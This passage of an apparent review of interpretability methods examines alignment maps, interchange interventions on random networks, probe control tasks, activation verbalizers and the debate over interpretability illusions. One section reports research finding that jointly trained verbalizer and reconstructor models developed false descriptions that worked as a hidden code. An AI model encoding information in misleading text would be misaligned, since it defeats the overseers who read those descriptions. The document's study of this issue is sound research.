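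The proof is therefore closer to Putnam's argument about systems with inputs and outputs, which Chalmers had to repair by adding a recorder and a dial to the system. A network with injective layers needs neither, because its hidden state already records the input, and the hidden states that no input produces take the place of the dial.

Whether the alignment map meets Chalmers's causal demands depends on which demand one takes:

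- It meets the demand for strong conditionals, but only for swaps built from real inputs. When someone carries out one of these swaps, the network's later layers really do cause the predicted answer. Putnam could not show anything like this for the rock.
- It meets the demand for separate parts only after the relabelling. The variable B1 has its own coordinate, but no part of the original layer corresponds to it. Putting B1 from input 3 into a run on input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 1) to (0, 13). The swap therefore overwrites h1, the neuron that holds the finished answer.
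- It escapes the argument from size. An alignment map reads every variable from the whole layer, so one shared record replaces the growing records that Chalmers's fakes had to keep in every region. With the economical map, each further two-valued variable adds at most one bit to it.

Interventions on different variables still do not disturb each other, but only in the new coordinates, which were chosen to meet this requirement.

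The map from the proof is also as useless for prediction as Putnam's. Suppose the four-input network receives a fifth input, 1, 1, 0, 0, which produces the hidden state (1, 5). The table has no row or column for it, and the existing entries don't indicate what should go there. The map-maker has to run the algorithm on the new combinations and choose new hidden states to match. A map learned from examples that gave the right answers on new inputs would need a different explanation, and Sutter and colleagues report that some of their learned maps did generalise in this way.

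## Alignment maps that succeed on untrained networks

To test whether the alignment maps that the theorem guarantees could be learned, Sutter and colleagues searched for them by gradient descent, including for networks with randomly initialized weights. An untrained network performs at chance and has had no opportunity to learn an algorithm. If a map can still align it with one, a similar alignment in a trained network is poor evidence that training produced the algorithm.

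### The pairs task with three kinds of map

The first experiments repeat the DAS study of the pairs task with a wider choice of maps. The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons, each item is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and after training the network answers more than 99% of cases correctly. The three kinds of map differ in how much they can rearrange a hidden state:

- The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is, and a greedy search chooses the neurons for each variable.
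- The orthogonal map rotates or reflects the hidden state, as in DAS.
- The reversible network is itself a neural network, built so that one can always run it backwards.

A layer of a reversible network splits the coordinates into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = u + F(v)
v′ = v + G(u′)

The alignment map computes u′ = u + F(v) and then v′ = v + G(u′), where F and G are small neural networks. The map is invertible whatever F and G compute, because subtracting G(u′) from v′ recovers v, and subtracting F(v) from u′ then recovers u. Extra layers or wider F and G let the map represent more complex nonlinear transformations.

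Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 others, which makes their scores more reliable than the original DAS ones. The orthogonal map reproduced the earlier pattern, in which IIA falls substantially by the third layer. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was near-perfect in every layer of the network being studied, both for the algorithm that checks the two pairs and for the one that records only whether the first pair matches. The earlier drop therefore shows where a rotation can find the variables, but it is much weaker evidence about where the network computes or uses them.

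With random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. That figure is the best of five runs with different random seeds. In untrained networks, the later layers were easier to align than the first.

The third algorithm, which copies the first item and leaves the rest to the final step, stayed near 50% under every map. A follow-up experiment suggests that the reversible network was probably too small for the map it needed, rather than that flexible maps can reject an algorithm or that gradient descent cannot learn the strange maps in the proof. The network fitted more than 99% of a training set of 1,000 interventions, but with all 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples.

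The trained network also makes this map hard to learn. No two of 1.28 million sampled inputs shared a hidden state in any of ten repetitions, so the first item should still be recoverable in principle. But training had moved inputs that agree about both pairs closer together. The closest two inputs that agree are about half as far apart as the closest two that disagree in the raw input (0.085 against 0.16), and about 1/45 as far apart in the third layer (0.00033 against 0.015). A map that copies the first item has to separate these nearby states. The copying algorithm did align to some extent in the first half of training, mostly in the third layer, but this alignment then faded.

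### Naming the recipient in a sentence

The second set of experiments uses language models and a task called indirect object identification. Each text introduces two people, says that one gives something to the other, and stops before the recipient's name. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango", for example, "Kristi gave it to" should lead to "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. Replacing the variable's value in this example with its value from a text in which the first person gives should therefore change the answer to "Kristi".

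The models come from the Pythia suite, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. Sutter and colleagues used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They intervened at the middle layer, assigned half of the coordinates to the variable, and trained each map for two passes over a million interventions.

Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect for each when the weights were random. The fully trained 31M and 70M models aligned less well than the same models before training. This may be because the hidden states of small models end up pointing in only a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to read the names and the word order.

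The theorem assumes that the network already solves the task, but a network that guesses when nobody intervenes can still reach an IIA of 100% on randomly chosen pairs of sentences. Only swaps between a sentence and itself require the network's ordinary answer to be right, and random pairs rarely include them. Every other swap can create a hidden state that no sentence produces, and the learned map determines which state that is.

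Failed searches are also hard to interpret. In a run of about 7,800 steps on the untrained 31M model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Anyone who had stopped at step 6,000 would probably have reported that no alignment existed. Sutter and colleagues also tested five versions of the 410M model trained from different random seeds. One never learned the task, and another learned it but did not align even under a complex map. They attribute the second case to poor training of the map, which they did not have the computing time to tune.

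### The map becomes simpler as training proceeds

The checkpoints of the 410M model show how much flexibility a map needs at each stage of training. The model starts doing the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
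| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Orthogonal map | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

At step 1,000 the model may be relying on how common each word is and ignoring the context. If so, its hidden states would have little effect on the output and would be harder to steer.

The simpler maps' scores do seem to reflect something the model learned, since the orthogonal map's score rises roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the model represents the variable linearly, but say they cannot formalize this intuition. They also found that the orthogonal map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

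### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

Unlike these experiments, a further task has a known right answer for the trained networks. Its input is six items in three pairs, and the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs also matches. The And-Or-And algorithm computes whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, then answers yes if either is true. The And-Or algorithm computes whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third pair matches, then answers yes if both are true.

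Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that interventions on its second layer had the effects And-Or-And requires, and another so that they had the effects And-Or requires. With identity and orthogonal alignment maps, each network aligned better with the algorithm used in its training. On the first network, And-Or-And aligned perfectly from the second layer, while And-Or reached about 0.75. On the second network, And-Or aligned perfectly and And-Or-And reached about 0.65. When the alignment maps were reversible networks, the difference almost vanished on the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly on the second.

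This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the results on random weights. An untrained network has no correct algorithm to identify, but these networks were designed to implement one, and the map did not distinguish it from the alternatives.

### Names that the map has not seen

Unlike the map in the proof, the learned maps often worked on inputs outside their training data. In the main experiment on naming the recipient, the maps scored perfectly on untrained models when tested on new sentences, although the names in those sentences also appeared in the training data.

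When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a separate set, even a complex map failed on the untrained 410M model. On the fully trained model, the reversible network still aligned perfectly and the orthogonal map scored reasonably high. In their discussion section, they describe the failure as if it applied to learned maps in general, but their detailed results show it only for the untrained model. Apparently, only the untrained model's map relied on the particular names in its training data.

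Alignment maps on untrained networks can succeed even on new inputs. In the pairs task, they scored above 80% on random vectors that never occurred in training. One possible reason is that a new vector resembles many that the map has seen. A new name, by contrast, has a random representation in an untrained model, unrelated to those of other names. The test with disjoint names covers one task and one model size, so it shows only that a demanding test can separate a trained network from an untrained one.

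### Other methods on random networks

Geiger and colleagues had already tried rotations on untrained networks, applying DAS to frozen random networks that answered the pairs task at chance level. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the size of the hidden layer. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA at all. IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They had predicted this because a larger layer contains more random structure to search through.

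The result for small networks supports the paper's conclusion that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for large networks counts against it, because a rotation still revealed directions that steered an untrained network's answers towards the algorithm's. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes the problem depend on the size of the layer instead of removing it.

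A related result concerns sparse autoencoders, a method that does not start from an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often judge the features automatically, by asking a language model to describe when a feature is active and then testing the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to randomly initialised transformers and reported the result in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. One possible explanation is that text has structure, such as words that recur in similar contexts, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature may then have a sensible description because of the text rather than anything the network learned.

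### What a random-network baseline can show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes to turn such comparisons into a statistical test. Its title alludes to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. The procedure applies the interpretability method to the trained network and to a number of randomised versions of it, and compares the scores:

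p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 19 random networks that all score lower than the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If untrained models match the trained model's score, as they did with flexible maps when the names overlapped, p is 1 and the score doesn't support the claim. A researcher can also randomise less drastically, by resetting only some blocks of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint. The 8-layer map on the 410M model would also fail the test with partly trained checkpoints, because it scored near-perfectly at every checkpoint.

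A low p shows that the score depends on something training put into the network, but that may not be the algorithm in question. On the task with six items, untrained networks often scored above 0.8 when the alignment maps were reversible networks, and trained networks scored perfectly even for the algorithm they had not been trained to use. If the untrained networks all stayed below the perfect score, the test would support the wrong algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* maintains that no artefacts of this kind can remain when the baseline includes fully randomised weights. This is true only of artefacts that also appear in random networks. To rule out artefacts that depend on training, a researcher has to compare rival algorithms on the same trained network.

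A high p does not refute the claim either. The network trained on And-Or-And encodes that algorithm's variables whether or not a flexible map also finds them in a random network. If the two networks tie, this combination of map and test data cannot settle the question, but a simpler map or a new set of names might.

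## When the decoding map does the computation instead of the network

A flexible decoding map can succeed on an untrained network because the map can compute things itself. When a researcher decodes a variable from a hidden state, the network may have already computed that variable, or the hidden state may only contain the information the map needs to compute it. The decoded values are the same either way. Godfrey-Smith's pail of water is an extreme example, in which the interface does nearly all the computation.

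### Two copied bits

Suppose a network takes two bits, x and y, as input and copies them exactly into its hidden state. A researcher wants to know whether the network computes their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum and applies a cut-off, can get three of the four inputs right. Answering 1 when x + y is above 0.5, for example, is wrong only for the input 1, 1. No linear decoder can get all four right, for the same reason that no weighted sum could separate "same" from "different" in the pairs task.

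Now give the decoder one hidden layer with two neurons:

- p = max(0, x − y)
- q = max(0, y − x)

The decoder outputs 1 when p + q is above 0.5, which is correct for all four inputs. But the hidden state contains only the input, so the decoder must have computed the exclusive-or. Its p and q are the same two neurons that the hand-built network used to check the first pair. The researcher has built the missing part of the network and mistakenly treated it as a tool for measuring the network.

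If the network's hidden state instead has a third unit, z, that holds the exclusive-or, a linear decoder only needs to check whether z is above 0.5.

| What the decoder reads | Linear decoder | Decoder with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| The raw input | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A hidden state that copies the input | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A hidden state with the extra unit z | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Only the linear decoder distinguishes the two networks, because it cannot compare the bits itself. This would not work for every variable. If the researcher were looking for "both bits are 1", the cut-off x + y > 1.5 would be right for all four inputs, so the linear decoder would compute the variable itself when applied to the copying network.

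Geiger, Harding and Icard's relabelling of the rival circuit has the same problem, because the map, not the circuit, compares D1 with D2.

An alignment map can do computation both when it converts a hidden state into coordinates and when it converts the altered coordinates back into a hidden state after each swap. In the four-input example from the proof, each swap wrote the algorithm's answer directly into h1, so the network never had to combine B1 with the second pair. A successful interchange intervention is therefore not enough to show that the network did the computation.

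### Aaronson's waterfall

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed using computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires as its input grows, to tell whether a system contributes anything to a computation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he replies to a version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments about a waterfall. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final ones. If n initial states are numbered from 1 to n, their final states can be given the same numbers in any order. The waterfall therefore appears to compute any reordering of those numbers, including one that represents a chess program.

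Four states are enough to make the waterfall "compute" an exclusive-or. We can label the initial states 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the final states they lead to 00, 01, 11 and 10. The first bit stays the same, and the second becomes the exclusive-or of the original two. But whoever wrote the labels had to work out each exclusive-or beforehand.

Aaronson asks what it would take to use the waterfall to choose a chess move:

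1. Convert the chess position into an initial state of the waterfall.
2. Let the water fall.
3. Read a good move from the final state.

Steps 1 and 3 need an efficient program. Aaronson thinks that any such program would almost certainly solve the chess problem itself and make no essential use of the waterfall. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that uses similar time and memory without consulting it. If so, there is an observer-independent reason to deny that the waterfall plays chess, contrary to what Searle thought.

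The conjecture is unproven, and someone might try to get around it by hiding the chess moves in the program's description of the waterfall's states. Aaronson replies that a computational problem always comes with a format for its inputs and outputs. Factoring a number would be trivial if the input were a list of its prime factors, but that isn't the problem people find hard.

Complexity theorists had already met this difficulty when defining the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Suppose a problem counted as hardest if a polynomial-time program with access to a solver for it could solve any other problem in P. Every problem in P would then qualify, because the program could ignore the solver and solve the other problem itself. Theorists therefore restrict the program to a weaker class,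 such as programs whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Aaronson draws the same lesson for waterfalls. He argues that a claim of equivalence between two computations has content only if something too weak to solve either problem can translate between them.

A decoding map that meets this condition cannot compute the variable from the raw input. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is far from meeting it, because it is a table that already contains the algorithm's answers. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, make a similar point about programs that consist of a huge lookup table. Such a program runs quickly only because its author computed the answers beforehand and stored them in the table.

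### Small tasks

Complexity theory describes how the resources a task needs grow with its size, so it is of little use for a task of fixed size. Aaronson discusses this problem for chess. On an n × n board, the time needed for perfect play provably grows faster than any power of n. On the ordinary 8 × 8 board, perfect play takes perhaps 10^60 steps, which the theory counts as efficient because the number is constant. Aaronson replies that such constants are rarely large enough in practice to make the theory misleading. It is also plain that 10^60 steps is too many for a decoder to carry out.

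The pairs task with binary items has only sixteen inputs, and a decoder can compare two bits with two neurons, so no decoder for this task is too complex to build. Even if we enlarge the task to n pairs and ask whether the number of mismatched pairs is even, a machine can answer for any n by reading the items in order and remembering two bits, the last item and the running result. A decoder with the small memory that theorists allow could therefore do the whole computation.

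A single task can also be extended to more than one family of tasks. Aaronson's example is the question of whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself). The question belongs both to the family covering all numbers, which people find hard when the numbers are large, and to the family covering numbers that end in 0, which they find easy. Someone has to choose the family before complexity theory can be used to determine how hard the question is.

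For small tasks, one can still ask his underlying question, which is whether the map solves the problem more easily with access to the system than without it. The help can be measured by how many fewer neurons or training examples the map needs, or how many fewer errors it makes. To decode the exclusive-or, the map needs two fewer neurons if it reads the unit z, but no fewer if it reads the copying network. Researchers who studied language models with probes soon disagreed about how to measure this kind of help.

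### Control tasks

By the late 2010s, researchers commonly used probes to find out what language models learn about grammar. A typical probe predicts a word's part of speech from the hidden state at that word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high score means that the hidden states encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. They pointed out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input.

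Their test was a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

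| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored only 0.1 points higher on the real tags but could memorise far more. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the usual way to restrain probes, but it did little to improve selectivity.

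The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that the probe can recognise the word more easily there, not that the layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

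Low selectivity shows that a probe could have computed the labels itself, but not that it did. There are sixteen ways to label the four inputs of the exclusive-or example with 0s and 1s. On the copying network, a linear decoder can learn fourteen of them, and a decoder with a hidden layer can learn all sixteen. On the network with the unit z, even the linear decoder can learn all sixteen, so it would have low selectivity even though z holds the exclusive-or.

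*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model by prompting it instead of attaching a classifier. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test indicated the opposite. The researchers therefore questioned the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone.

### The information-theoretic reply

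Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that learns it. They defined probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Apart from sampling error, a probe can only underestimate the difference H(T) − H(T | R), so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate and there is no reason to prefer a simple one. They also asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning a language involves memorising words.

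Pimentel and colleagues proved that, under their definition, if every sentence has its own hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. In the exclusive-or example, when the four inputs are equally likely, the raw input, the copied bits and the state with the unit z each carry one bit about the exclusive-or, so by this measure no network can deserve credit for a computation. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representation. The alignment theorem, from a paper Tiago Pimentel later co-wrote, also relies on different inputs having different hidden states.

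Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring how much more a representation reveals than a simple baseline does. For parts of speech, BERT improved on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, in only five of eleven languages. In several others, its estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory because BERT's states identify the word. The probes probably had too little data to extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended that later work define ease of extraction, though they offered no definition. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a single hidden layer can approximate any function if it is wide enough.

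### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had just proposed a measure that takes effort into account. Imagine that Alice has the hidden states and the correct tags, while Bob has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover the tags, including the cost of telling him how to predict them. One of their two methods, the online code, avoids sending the probe:

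1. Alice sends the first small block of tags without compression. With 45 possible tags, each costs about 5.5 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block.
3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log2 p bits, so good predictions are cheap.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags.

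If a variable is easy to extract, the probe can predict it after training on a few blocks of data, so the total code length is small. The total is larger when the probe has to compute or memorise the variable, because it needs more blocks before it predicts well.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the online code needed 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. The other method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave a similar ratio. Unlike accuracy, description length stayed stable across ten versions of the probe, so it did not require a search for a selective probe.

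The measure still depends on what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. If their family of probes has exclusive-or built in, decoding it from two copied bits will add little to the description length. A short description also shows only that the chosen probe can easily extract a variable, not that the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues find a similar problem with alignment maps, because without an assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

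Researchers still use these measures, although the dispute is unsettled. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the way to check a probe's accuracy, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length.

The best recent controls test for a specific shortcut a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers insert them into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, so they were detecting more than position.

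### Decoders that answer in words

In newer decoding methods, a language model called the verbalizer takes in the activations of another language model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in sentences. The verbalizer is often a copy of the target. It is a much more powerful decoding map than a probe, and it was also trained on text from a large part of the internet.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that use one model, the verbalizer, to describe a target model's activations in words. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training. On a standard benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT averaged 0.64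 and Patchscopes 0.38. The same model also averaged 0.64 when given only the text the target had read. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better than either method. High scores on this benchmark therefore can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target beyond the text it was reading.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the target's input text from its activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched LIT on most of the tasks, so it is plausible that a verbalizer also recovers the text and then answers from its own knowledge.

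To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target on their biographies. Both methods scored zero on questions about these people when the verbalizer had not seen the biographies. They also tested the reverse, where the verbalizer knew about the people and the target did not. A faithful decoder would have scored zero, but the two methods scored between 0.12 and 0.50. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values, but none could have come from the target. The experiments cover only models with about 8 billion parameters.

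A verbalizer's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activations lack it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer many kinds of questions about activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the oracle's ability to put it into words. The zero scores on invented people may therefore be partly because the verbalizers could not express what the target's activations contained.

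Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, have a built-in check on their descriptions. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. But the two models may use the description as a code, which would allow accurate reconstruction even if the description's ordinary meaning were false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, pairs trained together consistently developed false wording on which the reconstruction depended.

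Even an honest description may identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently proposed the same kind of autoencoder. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. In the exclusive-or example, "the first bit is 0 and the second is 1" would identify the hidden state perfectly without revealing whether the network had compared the bits. The usual training procedure may encourage such descriptions because, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the models first learn from summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the preceding text.

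More favourable evidence comes from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), which added and subtracted activations to form analogies in the style of "king minus man plus woman". The verbalizer's descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. No text had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer could not simply have been recovering an input text. Its descriptions must have depended on the activations themselves, although the researchers, not the network, had done the arithmetic.

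### Finding out where the work happens

The most direct test is to run the same map on the raw input. If it does equally well there, its success is not evidence that the network does the computation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes such a comparison. In one task, a language model tries to infer a writer's native language both from an English essay and from descriptions of the activations that the essay produced. Equal performance does not prove that the map ignored the network's computation, though. For example, the decoder with a hidden layer solves exclusive-or both from the raw input and from the state with the unit z.

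The comparison is therefore more informative with maps of several sizes. If a small map succeeds on the hidden state and fails on the input, the network has made the variable easier to extract. In the exclusive-or example, only the linear decoder shows this difference. Limiting the map's size can hide a real computation, because a network might store its result in a form that a small map cannot read. Random layers can also make some variables easier to extract, so the comparison should include an untrained network.

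Researchers can also test a decoding map by training it on random labels. If it learns them as easily as the real ones, its success on the real labels does not by itself show that the network computes them. Another test changes the hidden state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks a fixed list of candidate concepts, then replaces the original activation with a different one and checks whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the ranking comes from the decoder.

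Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when both read the same text. If, on many of these questions, the verbalizer gives its own answer from the text but switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, neither the verbalizer's own knowledge nor the text can explain the switch.

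## Spurious alignments with linear maps

A linear map can give a spurious alignment by joining two directions that are unrelated in the network, so that a swap picks up a difference along one and changes the output through the other. Linear maps may seem safer than many of the decoding maps that gave misleading results, because those maps could compute a variable themselves, while a rotation, the kind of map DAS learns, cannot compare two items or store a table of answers. Many researchers also expect networks to encode features as directions.

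### One direction with two jobs

The simplest swap copies a variable along a single direction v of length 1. The reading of a hidden state along v is how far the state extends in that direction. The swap moves the base by the difference between the two readings:

new state = base state + (source's reading − base's reading) × v

Swapping the readings along v between two inputs can change the output only if the readings differ and moving along v can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that v can get these two properties from different, unrelated directions.

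Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons, with h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3. The value of h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value of h2 would affect the output but never varies. Only h3 carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the swaps give:

| What the swap copies | New hidden state | Output |
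|---|---|---|
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Both h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

In the fourth row, the swap takes a difference of 4 from h1 and adds half of it to each of h1 and h2. The 2 added to h2 counts double, so the output is 5, as if the swap had copied the input. Copying all of h1 and h2 has no effect, although the successful direction lies within them.

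Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that some attention components detect which position the repeated name occupies, and later ones use this to pick the other name. This information passes between them through the residual stream, a running sum to which every component adds its output. Between them is an MLP layer, for which Wang's group had found no significant role in the task. The model compresses the activations of this layer's 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers before adding them to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the null space of the compressing weights.

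Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes name position, once in the MLP layer and once in the residual stream after it. They tested both directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name over the other. A fall of 100% removes the preference, and a larger fall reverses it. For the residual stream, the ineffective part is what the later, name-copying components cannot read.

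| What the swap copies | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output was removed. The direction in the residual stream did not, and it closely resembled the direction to which the name-copying components are most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP result was an illusion and the residual-stream result was faithful, although DAS had produced both.

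They expect such illusions in every MLP layer between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it, because the layer's activations will vary with the feature and some other direction in those activations can always write to the residual stream. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence for their interpretation, since random weights cannot have learned anything about name position.

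A second experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, tested facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. DAS found directions that made the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", and again the effect vanished without the ineffective part. A method for editing facts could likewise open a new route to the answer, which would explain why it works even on layers that do not seem to store the facts.

### The reply

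Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard the MLP direction as part of how the network represents information, and think an interpretability method should be able to find it.

They first criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. The preference can also fall a lot when the behaviour hardly changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap reduces it to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components of this strength would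 together reliably change the answer.

The experiment on facts is more vulnerable because it fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested that direction on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction supports only a dummy algorithm that returns the source's answer. The direction probably would not work for other facts.

They then apply Makelov and colleagues' test to h3 in the copying network. This direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. Swapping with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, and so keeps only 20% of the original effect. The test therefore rejects a direction that both sides accept as genuine.

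However, this result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before swapping. Wu and colleagues say that this would make the loss even larger, but here it removes the loss. The hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The direction between h1 and h2 also passes the rescaled test, because the network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden state. Without rescaling, the direction between h1 and h2 keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. The test therefore cannot identify the illusion in this network, with or without rescaling.

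Wu and colleagues' general point does not depend on the example. Inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, including some that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ineffective part. A large ineffective part is a reason to suspect that a direction is spurious, and the size of its contribution matters, but it isn't proof.

Both sides accept that the copying network looks different when its hidden layer is rotated. In suitable coordinates, the direction between h1 and h2 plays the role of h3, and the network copies its input in two ways that partly cancel, as in x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues reply that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations. They think the boundaries between components matter because attention and MLP layers have different functions.

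### Parasite features

The dispute concerned a direction that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, show that the same thing can happen with two directions that the network does use, for different purposes. They define them as follows:

- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs by some feature. For a threshold δ_disc above 0, the reading is above δ_disc for every input with the feature and below −δ_disc for every input without it.
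- A **steering direction** controls some behaviour. For a threshold δ_steer above 0, the network shows the behaviour whenever the reading is above δ_steer, and the opposite behaviour whenever it is below −δ_steer.

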